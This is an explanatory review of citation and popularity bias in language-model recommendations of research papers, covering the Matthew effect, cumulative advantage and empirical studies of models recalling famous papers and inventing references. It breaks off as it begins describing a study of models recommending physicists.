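# Popularity and citation bias in language model recommendations of research directions

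## What citation and popularity bias are, and how they are measured

Citation bias, in a language model that gives research advice, is the tendency to recommend highly cited papers more often than a stated comparison list does. Popularity bias is the broader tendency to favour papers, people or topics that are already well known. Both terms describe a difference between the model's recommendations and a comparison list, so a claim of either bias is hard to interpret unless it specifies that list.

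Suppose a researcher new to a field asks a model for ten papers to read and three project ideas. Six of the papers are among the most cited in the field, and all three projects are on its busiest topic. That may be good advice for one beginner, but if every beginner gets roughly the same answer, the famous papers gain new readers while the others do not.

### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

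Attention in science was uneven long before people asked computers what to read. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. He named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given." Merton's definition covered credit given to people, but writers now also apply the term to papers, because highly cited papers tend to gain further citations faster.

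Merton argued that scientists cannot read everything, so they look for cues to what deserves their time, and an author's reputation is a convenient one. He cited an American Psychological Association study which found that authors' identities accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read.

Showing that famous scientists get more credit than their work deserves is harder, because they may simply write better papers. Twenty years later, Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* reported a case close to a controlled comparison. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together and published them back to back in the same journal issue, alternating the order of their names. Lewontin was better known to the papers' readers. The paper that listed him first had about 525 citations, and the one that listed Hubby first had about 310. One paper described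 a method and the other applied it, so some of the gap may come from the difference in content. The wider evidence is mixed. Merton also noted a study of chemists and biochemists in which inequality in publishing grew as a cohort aged, while inequality in citation rates did not.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described cumulative advantage mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his model, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number of citations it already has, plus one. The added one represents publication itself; without it, an uncited paper could never receive a first citation.

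If one of two equally good papers has nine citations and the other has none, their weights (citations plus one) are 10 and 1, so the first receives the next citation with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Of the next 110 citations shared between them, the first is expected to receive 100 and the second 10. Their expected totals are then 109 and 10, although the calculation uses no information about either paper's content.

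The process can produce unequal results by chance alone, even from identical starting points. Price imagined an urn with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a success, and the ball goes back with an extra red one. Drawing black ends the run. The chance of success is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4, and in general (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes. The expected share of urns that reach at least n successes is 1/(n+1). So out of 1,200 identical urns, on average 600 never succeed, 200 succeed exactly once, 100 succeed exactly twice, and 12 reach 99 successes or more.

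Real citation counts look much like this. Price's theory predicted that in an index covering one year, the number of papers with n citations would fall roughly as 1/n³ for large n, and he measured an exponent of 3.2 in the 1967 index. The fit shows that cumulative advantage could produce the skew, but not that papers start out equal, because real differences in quality can also produce a skewed distribution. Price also left out the second half of Merton's verse, in which those who have little lose even that, so an uncited paper in his model loses nothing and only falls behind papers that are cited.

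### What a model recommends, and where it gets it

A model can pass this skew on when it recommends papers, people or directions, meaning topics, agendas or project ideas. Papers are the easiest to study because each has a citation count. For people, researchers use citation totals, seniority or the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. A project idea has no citation count, so researchers have to assign it to a topic and measure how crowded that topic is. The answer depends on how finely they divide the topics. A result about reference lists therefore doesn't automatically apply to project ideas.

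The causes of a skew also depend on whether the model uses a search tool. Without one, the model relies on parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can produce from its trained weights. That depends partly on its training data, and *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that the titles of more highly cited papers appear more often, on average, in two large training corpora. With retrieval, software first fetches documents from an index and places them in the model's input, and the model selects from them. A skew can then arise because the index omits papers, the search ranks them too low to reach the model, or the model receives them but doesn't recommend them. Any of these could produce the same skewed list of ten, but the remedies would differ.

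### Three comparisons

The most natural baseline for a model's suggestions is what human authors cited. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) hid the references in published papers, asked models to fill the gaps from memory, and compared the suggestions with the original references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) also compares model and human references in masked citation slots. Models sometimes invent references, and an invented paper has no citation count, so citation counts can be compared only for suggested papers that exist. In the 2026 study, the share of slots that matched a real database record ranged from 39.5% to 81.9%, depending on the model. The human references are not a neutral baseline either, because the people who chose them were themselves subject to the Matthew effect.

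Another approach keeps the papers the same and changes only the information about their standing. Merton (1968) describes an accidental case in which a committee of the British Association rejected a manuscript that was missing its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank, then discovered its merits on learning that the author was Lord Rayleigh. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) give a model a set of papers with real titles and abstracts, ask it to recommend the best one, and repeat the request with altered authority metadata (author names, h-indices, affiliations, venue and citation count). The flip rate is the share of recommendations that change.

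The paper calls such a change bias because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question, and the content relevant to that question had not changed. It would not be bias, the paper adds, if the user had asked for highly cited work, which seems right. The design isolates the effect of visible status very well, but it provides little evidence about a model that recommends papers from memory and recalls famous ones more easily.

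A third yardstick is the makeup of the whole literature. It is the strictest, because most papers have hardly any citations. Merton's 1988 article quotes a count of some nineteen million articles from 1961 to 1980, of which 0.3% had more than a hundred citations. Scholarly search and recommender systems raised this problem well before language models did. Färber, Coutinho and Yuan (2023), in *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems*, describe a test that plots how popular an item is against how often a system recommends it. An even-handed system would give a nearly flat line, and four older algorithms, run on data from the reference-sharing site CiteULike, gave steeply rising ones. (Language models need not be worse than such systems. Jinadu and colleagues mention a study of film recommendation that found less popularity bias in language models than in traditional recommenders.)

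The bias measured in the new researcher's ten papers depends on what they are compared with. Suppose the field has 1,000 papers, 50 of them highly cited, and the model picked its ten from forty that a search tool had fetched. Human authors writing on the same question cited twenty papers, twelve of them from those 50. Suppose also that someone swaps the author names, venues and citation counts among the forty candidates and repeats the request, and the model returns the same ten titles.

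| Comparison | The model's list | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human authors cited | 6 of 10 highly cited | 12 of 20 highly cited | No bias |
| Same content, altered metadata | Ten titles | The same ten titles | No bias |
| The whole literature | 6 of 10 highly cited | 50 of 1,000 highly cited | Twelve times over-represented |

The results can also differ in other ways without contradicting each other. If the swap had led the model to replace four of its ten titles with papers newly given famous authors, the model would fail the metadata test even though its original list matched the human one exactly.

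Measuring bias requires defining how citations would be distributed if a model had no preference. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write short texts citing at most ten papers from random sets of thirty, drawn from a pool of 120 real papers. They invented the authors' names, reassigned the years, and hid venues and citation counts. If citations were spread evenly, any twelve papers would receive 10% of them. With random picking, the twelve most-cited papers would receive 15.6%, because some papers are picked more often by chance. The models gave their top twelve between 23.3% and 30.2%.

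Human experts did a subset of 53 tasks, and their top twelve received 18.9%. Random picking on those same tasks gives 18.7%, so the human figure is not a sign of favouritism, even though it is well above 10%. One annotator completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so the human result depends largely on one person. It's not clear that the models' excess is citation bias in the sense used here. The models could not see who was famous, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether they had absorbed a consensus about which papers get cited or had converged on an idea of what a citable paper reads like.

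### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

If 60% of the papers that human authors cite are highly cited, a model whose references are also 60% highly cited reproduces the human preference for popular papers, and a model at 80% amplifies it. Distinguishing reproduction from amplification requires comparing the model's references with human choices. Algaba and colleagues report amplification for references that models write from memory.

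Price's two papers show why the difference matters over time. The more-cited paper starts with 10/11 of the weight and receives, on average, 10/11 of new citations, so its expected share stays at about 91% even as the absolute gap widens. If a recommender instead sends it 99% of new citations, its share rises, and the next round starts from that higher share. Färber and colleagues describe a similar loop in older recommenders, which developers retrain on clicks from earlier recommendations. For language models, the recommendations would have to affect citations in published papers that later enter training data and search indexes. That is plausible, but comparing reference lists at a single point in time can't show that it happens.

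A model that only reproduces human citation bias can still do harm. If a hundred researchers each cite ten papers, six of them famous, they will each choose a different four for the rest. A model that matches the researchers' average citation count but recommends the same four to everyone narrows what people read, and comparing average citation counts would not reveal this.

Citations carry some information about quality, so preferring cited work is not in itself an error. How much they carry depends on the field and on what one means by quality. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) concludes that citation counts are imperfect indicators of article quality in most fields and useless in some arts and humanities. It suggests that they probably reflect a paper's significance better than its rigour or originality, and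 mentions a medical journal in which citation counts and expert ratings were almost uncorrelated.

So a model that relies on citations may be using a weak but real signal, as Merton's busy readers did when they looked at the author's name. A newcomer who asks for ten papers to learn a field from should probably read several that are widely cited, if only to follow what colleagues are talking about. A topic's popularity is much more ambiguous evidence when the newcomer asks for three project ideas, because the problem may be important but many people are already working on it.

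## Reference lists written from memory

Algaba and colleagues tested references that language models wrote from memory for machine learning papers in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, several of the same researchers reported a second experiment with sixty times as many papers from across the sciences. In both experiments, the models suggested papers with far more citations than those the human authors had picked. This gap is hard to interpret because the comparison excludes the many references that the models invented.

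### Filling the gaps in 166 machine learning papers

The first experiment used 166 papers from four leading machine learning conferences, with 3,066 references in total. Algaba and colleagues gave the model each paper's author and conference details, abstract and introduction, with every citation in the text replaced by a number in square brackets. They asked the model to name a reference for each number, then compared its answers with the references the paper actually cited.

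They ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4 five times in November 2023. The papers had all appeared online after that model's training cut-off, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. In July 2024 they added three runs each of GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version), whose training data may have included the papers.

The researchers checked which suggestions were real by matching titles and authors against Semantic Scholar, a bibliographic database. They found that 64.4% of GPT-4's suggestions existed, compared with 72 to 74% of GPT-4o's and 84 to 90% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4 was clearly not reproducing the hidden lists, since only about 7% of its suggestions were the reference the authors had put at that position, or 13% where the position could be matched to a single reference. Its suggestions also varied between runs, with any two runs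 sharing about 17% of them.

The real papers GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the ground truth references. Part of this gap arises because the human authors also tended to cite better-known work in the positions where GPT-4 named a real paper. Comparing only those positions reduces the gap slightly, to 1,257.

Age could also produce a citation gap, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and GPT-4's suggestions were older on average. Algaba and colleagues therefore split the references into six periods by publication year. The suggestions had the higher median citation count in every period, and the difference was largest for papers from 1988 or earlier and for those from 2010 onwards. The gap also persisted in separate comparisons of papers with similar title lengths, the same number of authors, and the same venue.

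These comparisons each covered only one trait, so a combination of traits could still explain some of the gap. They also didn't cover how general a paper is. Suppose an introduction cites a specialised paper on predicting the properties of drug molecules, and the model instead suggests the best-known paper on neural networks for graphs. That paper may fit the sentence and have fifty times the citations. The suggestion still counts as citation bias as defined here, but it would come from answering too generally, and asking the model for more specific papers might reduce it.

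### Ten thousand papers across the sciences

Machine learning is unusual in having a few enormously cited papers and very fast turnover. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) widened the test to 10,000 papers in 19 fields, sampled at random from 17.5 million published in top-quartile journals between 1999 and 2021.

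The task was also closer to what a researcher might type. The researchers gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had cited, 274,951 in total. The model produced 274,497, of which 116,939 matched a record in SciSciNet, a large bibliographic database, giving an existence rate of about 43%. The true rate is probably a little higher, because when the researchers checked 100 suggestions by hand, all 42 matches were correct but five of the 58 unmatched ones were also real papers.

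In every field, the existing suggestions had a higher median citation count than the ground truth references. About 90% of these suggestions were among the most-cited 10% of papers from their field and year, and over 60% were among the most-cited 1%. These ranks compare papers only within the same field and year, so neither age nor differences between disciplines can explain them. Books don't explain the gap either, although GPT-4o suggested somewhat more of them than human authors cite and books collect many citations. The journal articles it suggested had citation counts comparable to those of the books in the ground truth lists.

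Among the model's references that could be checked, the share in the top 1% was more than twice the share among the human ground truth references, which was therefore roughly 30% or less. An even draw from the literature would give 1%, so the human lists were already heavily skewed towards famous papers.

### What the invented references hide

More than half of GPT-4o's suggestions are missing from these figures, probably not at random. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous paper correctly, perhaps because that paper appears more often in its training data. Similarly, in the machine learning experiment, GPT-4 invented references at the positions where the human authors had cited the least-known papers.

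This could produce a large gap without any preference for famous work. Suppose that 28% of the ground truth references are top-1% papers, and that the model's full list has the same share. If the model gets only the most-cited 43% of its list right and garbles the rest, then 28 of every 43 correct references, or 65%, are top-1% papers. The experiment found a similar figure, 60%, which is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own.

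To address the problem, Algaba and colleagues compared each paper's suggested references that exist with an equal number of its most-cited ground truth references. For example, if a paper has 20 ground truth references and the model suggests 20, of which 8 exist, they would compare those 8 with the paper's 8 most-cited ground truth references.

| References | Citation counts | Median |
|---|---|---|
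| All 20 ground truth references | 2,000; 1,200; 800; 600; 500; 400; 300; 250; 200; 150; 120; 100; 80; 60; 50; 40; 30; 20; 10; 5 | 135 |
| The 8 most cited of those 20 | 2,000; 1,200; 800; 600; 500; 400; 300; 250 | 550 |
| The 8 existing generated references | 9,000; 4,000; 2,500; 1,500; 900; 700; 400; 150 | 1,200 |

Comparing the medians directly gives a gap of 1,065 citations (1,200 minus 135). If the model had started from a list like the human one and lost the twelve least-cited references, the remaining eight would have had a median of 550. Their actual median is 1,200, so a gap of 650 citations remains even under this worst-case assumption about which references went missing.

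A gap also remained in the real data and was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 fields. The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. Philosophy contributed only 15 papers, so a real difference could easily be missed. A small sample is a less likely explanation for medicine, which was one of the largest fields. For medical papers, the loss of obscure references could account for everything the control measured.

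That result doesn't show that GPT-4o is unbiased in medicine, because the control is deliberately strict. It assumes that the model loses exactly the least-cited references, which a real model won't do every time. If the model also loses some highly cited ones, the fair comparison is with a less-cited set of ground truth references, and the gap is larger than the control suggests.

The control can't recover the twelve missing references. In the invented example, all twelve might have been garbled versions of real papers with fewer than 100 citations. The median of the full list of 20 would then be below 100, lower than the human median of 135. The eight remaining references would still be very famous, but the median of the model's choices as a whole would show no bias towards highly cited papers. So the control shows that the usable part of the list is more famous than simple losses from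 a human-like list would explain, but it doesn't show what the model would suggest if it could recall every paper equally well.

This distinction matters less to someone using the list, because a researcher who checks the 20 references and discards the invented ones is left with eight famous papers either way.

### Models that invent fewer references

If the gap came mostly from losing obscure references, it should shrink as models invent fewer references. In the machine learning experiment, Algaba and colleagues report that the results hold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though nearly nine in ten of its references existed. Losing a tenth of a list can't move its median very far. I would put more weight on this than on the control for the larger experiment, but Claude may have already seen the papers.

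They also gave GPT-4 a second attempt, telling it which references did not exist and asking for replacements. This raised the share of references that existed to about 87%, and the replacements were almost the same as the original suggestions on every characteristic measured, including citations. But the second prompt may have encouraged safe, famous choices because it asked specifically for papers that exist.

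The closest test on newer models is *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which audited ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. The median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 invented the most references and had the lowest medians. If the high citation counts came from excluding references that couldn't be confirmed, the models that invented the most should have had the highest medians. The ten models differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

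The audit shows that the skew was still present in early 2026, at least in some small models. It doesn't show amplification, because its baseline is the typical paper in a field, not what human authors cite.

### Relevance, self-citation and repeated suggestions

The famous papers GPT-4o listed were mostly on topic. In the larger experiment, Algaba and colleagues used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They measured how close each reference's title was to the title and abstract of the paper it was meant for. The generated references were about as close as the ground truth references, and much closer than references from other papers in the same field.

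This is good evidence that the model did not simply name famous papers regardless of the question, but weaker evidence that it named the right ones. The invented references scored slightly higher than the real ones, so a title can do well on this measure just by sounding relevant.

GPT-4o also suggested fewer self-citations in every field, even though the prompt gave the authors' names. This may correct a human bias, since people have reasons other than relevance to cite themselves. But some self-citations are useful because they lead readers to earlier steps of the same project. A researcher's previous papers are also often little known, so omitting them could explain part of the citation gap. The experiment didn't separate the two effects.

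Of the suggested references that exist, only 8.8% appeared in the actual reference list of the paper they were meant for, 22.2% appeared in the actual list of at least one paper in the sample, and 28.7% overlapped between different papers. Algaba and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the model keeps suggesting the same references. Human authors also cite many of the same papers, so the overlap shows a narrowing only if human reference lists overlap less.

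### Lists that look human

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, used the same 10,000 papers and GPT-4o references to test whether a skewed list can be spotted from how its papers cite one another. They turned each list into a citation graph, in which every paper is a point and a line joins two papers if one cites the other. After discarding papers for which GPT-4o had produced no real reference, they had about 9,200 human graphs and as many GPT-4o graphs, and they trimmed the human ones to match the GPT-4o ones in size.

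They then trained a classifier to tell the human graphs from the generated ones, using only structural features such as the number of connections and how tightly the papers cluster. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same features separated human lists from randomly reshuffled references with 90% accuracy, so the method could detect artificial lists when their structure differed from that of human lists.

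This is consistent with the citation gap, because the graphs record only links among the papers on a list. A paper with 50 citations and a paper with 50,000 can occupy the same position in a graph, so a model's bibliography can have the same link structure as a human one and still consist of much more famous papers.

Embeddings of the titles raised accuracy in identifying the model's lists to 83%, and graph neural networks, which combine the titles with the links between papers, reached 93%. Mobini and colleagues repeated the procedure with the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Structure alone gave 54%, titles 77% and the graph neural networks about 94%. A title-based classifier trained only on GPT-4o's lists still reached 72% on Claude's, so the two models' lists share some of the features that make them recognisable.

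That factor is still unknown, but the study mentions recency, prestige and a preference for methods over theory as possibilities for later work. The high accuracy therefore shows that models choose differently from people, but it is not a second measurement of citation bias.

### Studies that found no extra preference

The idea that language models favour famous papers dates from at least 2023, when Eduard Petiska asked ChatGPT to write literature reviews in ten subfields of environmental science. According to *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), he found that it favoured older, highly cited publications from renowned journals. In his title, Petiska attributes this to Google Scholar's citation counts, but we can't tell the cause from the reference lists alone. His observation is now mainly of historical interest, since later experiments used many more papers and a clearer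 comparison.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the pattern extended to other disciplines, and their results are often cited as evidence both for and against it. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a model from Tsinghua University, to recommend 50 papers in each of four areas: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They repeated each request at three times of day. Their results table lists the hypothesis that models tend to recommend papers with higher citation counts as "Rejected", but they state in the abstract that models do have this tendency.

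The comparison list largely explains this result. For each area, the researchers sorted papers by citation count and then screened them by hand to choose 50 "important" ones. The models' recommendations had fewer citations on average than these papers, and it would have been very surprising if they had had more. If the list had simply been the 50 most-cited papers in the area, no other 50 papers could have had a higher average, and the hypothesis would have failed whatever the models recommended.

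Suppose the classics have a median of 20,000 citations, the model's recommendations 8,000, and a typical paper in the field 10. The recommendations then have less than half the citations of the classics but 800 times those of a typical paper. A test against the classics would show that the model recommends less-cited papers, while a test against ordinary reference lists would probably show the opposite.

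The result is also harder to interpret because Tian and colleagues counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, reasoning that citation counts in computer science are high. A real but little-known paper therefore counted as an error, just like an invented one. This rule suits a test of whether models can name the classics, but it is a poor fit for a test of popularity bias, where the little-known papers are the ones of interest.

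GLM-4 was an exception to the study's general pattern. Most of what it returned was little-cited work, but the researchers left it out of their later plots because so few of its recommendations were usable. Not every model produces a list of famous papers, but GLM-4 made too many errors to be a good guide to neglected research.

An earlier short paper by three of the same researchers, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), adds little to the later study, though it is sometimes taken as independent support. Tian, Liu and Bu used the same prompts, versions of the same three model families and the same 100-citation rule. Their comparison list was also made up of classics, so the paper has the same weakness as the later study. They concluded that models have no "extra preference" for highly cited documents, with error rates of 42.5 to 48%. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) nevertheless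 cites the paper as confirming that models reinforce the Matthew effect.

*Who Gets Recommended?* also reports that, in machine learning, the recommended papers were less disruptive on average than the classics, meaning that they more often developed existing lines of work than displaced them. This may partly be an effect of the comparison, since a list of classics probably contains an unusual number of disruptive papers. The researchers had planned to include "ethical AI" and AI in healthcare, but dropped such interdisciplinary topics after a pilot in which most of the recommended papers were fake. Their figures therefore describe the topics for which models recall the literature best.

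When asked for 50 scholars instead of papers, the models gave lists whose make-up by gender, race and country did not differ significantly from that of a list of 50 important scholars. This shows only that the models matched the existing make-up of the field's elite, which was mostly male.

The comparison list also helps explain why studies disagree about whether models favour new or old papers. Tian and colleagues found a preference for recent work, but they compared it with classics, which tend to be old. Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4's suggestions were older than the references in new machine learning papers. In the larger experiment, GPT-4o's full output was more recent than the ground truth because of the invented references, while the existing ones had the same median year as the ground truth.

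*Citing Less Critically* suggests that newer models cite older work than humans do, especially when the citation is meant to contrast or disagree. This pattern appeared in five of six models and was statistically significant in four, where the papers cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.1 years older than the human choices (2.8 years for GPT-5.1). A researcher who relies on such a model to find opposing views may get arguments that the field has already moved past.

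## Why models recall famous papers and scientists best

Language models reproduce references to famous papers more reliably than references to obscure ones. The usual explanation is that famous papers appear more often in the training data. Experiments on papers and on people broadly support this explanation, although most use citation counts as a stand-in for frequency because developers rarely publish their training data.

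### How repetition becomes recall

Every article that cites a paper repeats the paper's authors, title and venue in its reference list. Lecture notes, blog posts and online discussions often repeat some of these details. The title of a paper with 5,000 citations therefore appears in thousands of documents. A paper with five citations may appear in only a handful, and the training data may not include all of them.

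During training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. If the same title occurs a thousand times, the procedure makes much the same adjustment a thousand times. A title that occurs twice has far less effect on the weights, and later training on other text may undo that effect.

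Small differences in the probability of each correct token matter because a title is several tokens long. Suppose a title has ten tokens and the model picks each one at random according to its probabilities. The model will produce the whole title about 90% of the time if every correct token has a probability of 0.99, but only about 11% of the time if every correct token has a probability of 0.8.

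When a model strays from a real title, it continues with tokens that are likely to appear in a reference on that topic. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example from marketing. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of grouping customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 returned a nonexistent article by Chitturi and three co-authors called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the surnames come from the author list of a real marketing paper, the title begins like that of another, and the journal it cited is real.

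Repetition probably affects which paper a model names as well as whether it gets the details right. Text about a topic often goes on to mention the topic's best-known paper, so the topic's name alone makes a model more likely to start writing that paper's title. A little-known paper may fit the request better, but few documents link it to the words in the request.

Earlier privacy research had found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the training data contain more copies of it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) extended this idea from exact wording to facts. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear in only a few documents. According to Niimi's summary, models answer a question more accurately when their training data contain more documents relevant to it.

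Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* cites two other studies that found the same pattern using different measures of how common a fact is. Mallen and colleagues (2022) found that models recall frequently encountered facts more accurately. Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested several models on facts from Wikipedia, and all of them, including GPT-4, did much worse on facts from rarely visited pages. Both studies concern general knowledge, and a reference is harder to recall than the name of a capital city because it has many parts, most of them arbitrary.

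### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi tested the idea directly on references. Without letting GPT-4.1 search, he asked it for five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics, such as diffusion models and vision transformers. Each of the 100 records had to include authors, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. He then looked up every record in Google Scholar by hand.

Only 15 records were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, such as an invented co-author or the wrong journal, and 17 matched no paper.

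To measure how accurate the records were, Niimi compared the embedding of each generated record with that of the real one. A similarity of 1 means the two are effectively the same. Among 81 records of papers that exist, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, similarity rises by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations, from about 0.53 at 100 citations to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.94 at 10,000.

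A record can score fairly high on this measure despite several errors. One with fabricated co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and page numbers still had a similarity of about 0.8.

Niimi also looked for thresholds. He rescaled the similarities so that the worst record had a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve. For a paper with c citations, the curve is

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.36 − 0.523 ln c))

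The curve reaches its midpoint, 0.5, where ln c = 2.36/0.523 ≈ 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from making up plausible details to recalling a specific record. But the fitted curve rises very gradually, from 0.24 at 10 citations to 0.5 at 90, 0.8 at 1,250 and 0.92 at 10,000.

Niimi based the second threshold, about 1,200 citations, on a cluster of near-perfect records on the graph rather than on the curve. The least-cited paper in that cluster had 1,248 citations. He describes records above this level as reproduced nearly verbatim, but his own examples include several exceptions. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, year and page numbers for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, even though that paper had 12,218 citations. In this sample, near-perfect recall starts to appear at roughly 1,200 citations, but the records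 for many papers above that level still contain errors.

The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence than Niimi's comparison of more-cited and less-cited records, because it uses only papers that exist. For the comparison, Niimi split the 100 records at the median of 818 citations and scored each one 2 if it was correct, 1 if it was partly wrong and 0 if it was invented. The average was 1.245 in the upper half and 0.725 in the lower half. These averages add up only if the split included all 17 invented records, even though invented papers have no citations. If he counted them as having zero citations, they all fell in the lower half. Leaving them out would then raise the lower average to about 1.09 and remove more than two-thirds of the difference.

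### Which parts of a reference come first

Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong records and compared the fields' accuracy with the paper's citation count. The comparison shows which details a model gets right first as a paper becomes better known.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from low citation counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from low citation counts |
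| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No relationship |

This order fits the training-frequency explanation well, because some details of a paper appear in the training data far more often than others. People mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary prose and online discussion, but they rarely write out its page numbers outside a reference list.

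The year is an exception, because reference lists nearly always include it. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. But GPT-4.1 may simply have copied the year from his prompt, which included a request for "recent" papers and a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty records that he analyses in detail are dated 2023. If GPT-4.1 did copy the template, the experiment provides little evidence of how well models recall dates.

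Frequent repetition can also cause errors when several famous papers resemble each other. GPT-4.1 produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and listed Ian Goodfellow as first author. The title seems to combine "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020), both by Goodfellow and colleagues, with similarly titled surveys by other researchers. Niimi matched it to a real paper with 19,612 citations, so a lack of exposure is an unlikely cause.

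The study's main weakness is that it covers only one model and one discipline, with five papers per topic. The thresholds would probably change with a different model or a larger sample. Niimi mentions a later test with 1,000 records in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invented references. This suggests that the problem persists in newer models, though it may begin at different citation counts.

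GPT-4.1 also chose the papers itself. A little-known paper could enter the sample only if the model recalled it well enough for someone to identify it, so the results probably overstate how well the model recalls little-known papers.

Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of how often a paper appears in the training data. Niimi collected them in October 2025, sixteen months after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and some papers had become much better known by then. A paper can also be widely discussed on websites but rarely cited, or the reverse. A direct test would vary how often a paper appears in the training data and keep everything else the same.

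### Questions about papers the model didn't choose

Thelwall reversed the task by giving GPT-4o-mini the title and abstract of 64,055 journal articles from 2021 and asking it to guess each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and citation count, again without a web search. The articles included about 1,000 of the most cited that year, about 1,000 with no citations, and those from eight large journals. He then asked GPT-4.1 and five smaller models the same questions about the highly cited and uncited articles.

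| Model | Articles | Correct journal | Correct year | Correct affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Uncited | 2.7% | 29.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Highly cited | 32.6% | 48.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Uncited | 6.4% | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Highly cited | 56.8% | 57.0% | 18.5% |

GPT-4o-mini was wrong more often than right on all three questions, even for highly cited articles (median 784 citations). GPT-4.1 did better, identifying the journal and the year for a small majority of these articles. Thelwall counted an affiliation as correct if it matched that of any of an article's authors, so the affiliation figures are generous.

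Both models did better on highly cited articles, as the training-frequency explanation predicts, but part of the improvement may come from guessing. Highly cited articles often appear in famous journals, which are natural guesses. GPT-4o-mini's most common answer for these articles was *Nature*.

The eight single-journal sets are useful here because all the articles in a set have the same correct answer. Articles in *Physical Review B* and *Energies* both had a median of nine citations, yet GPT-4o-mini named the right journal for 41.7% of the *Physical Review B* articles and only 0.3% of the *Energies* articles. Within a journal, the answers weren't reliably better for more cited articles either. In the *Chemical Engineering Journal*, accuracy was lower for the more cited articles. One of them had 448 citations, but GPT-4o-mini placed it in another journal, dated it two years late and estimated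 that it had no citations.

These results seem to conflict with Niimi's examples of famous references reproduced almost perfectly, particularly since both studies used GPT-4.1. The main difference is who picked the papers. A model asked for five papers on diffusion models can name the titles it reproduces best. Thelwall picked the articles from every discipline, so they included ones the model recalled poorly. People who ask for recommendations let the model pick, so they may overestimate how much of the literature it can recall.

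Among the highly cited articles, GPT-4o-mini's estimates of citation counts had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real counts, and the correlation was below 0.08 within each of the eight journals. It therefore seems unlikely that such a model relies on stored citation counts to recommend famous papers. Repetition could make some titles easier to produce even if the model cannot report their citation counts.

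Thelwall concludes that if a model can't connect an abstract to its journal, it will rarely be able to use the article's reputation when asked to judge the text. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but less so for a model that can name the journal of more than half of the most cited articles.

### Asking for physicists

If repetition explains which papers a model recalls, it should also affect which scientists it names. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families to recommend physicists. They repeated the same prompts three times a day for a month, beginning in December 2024.

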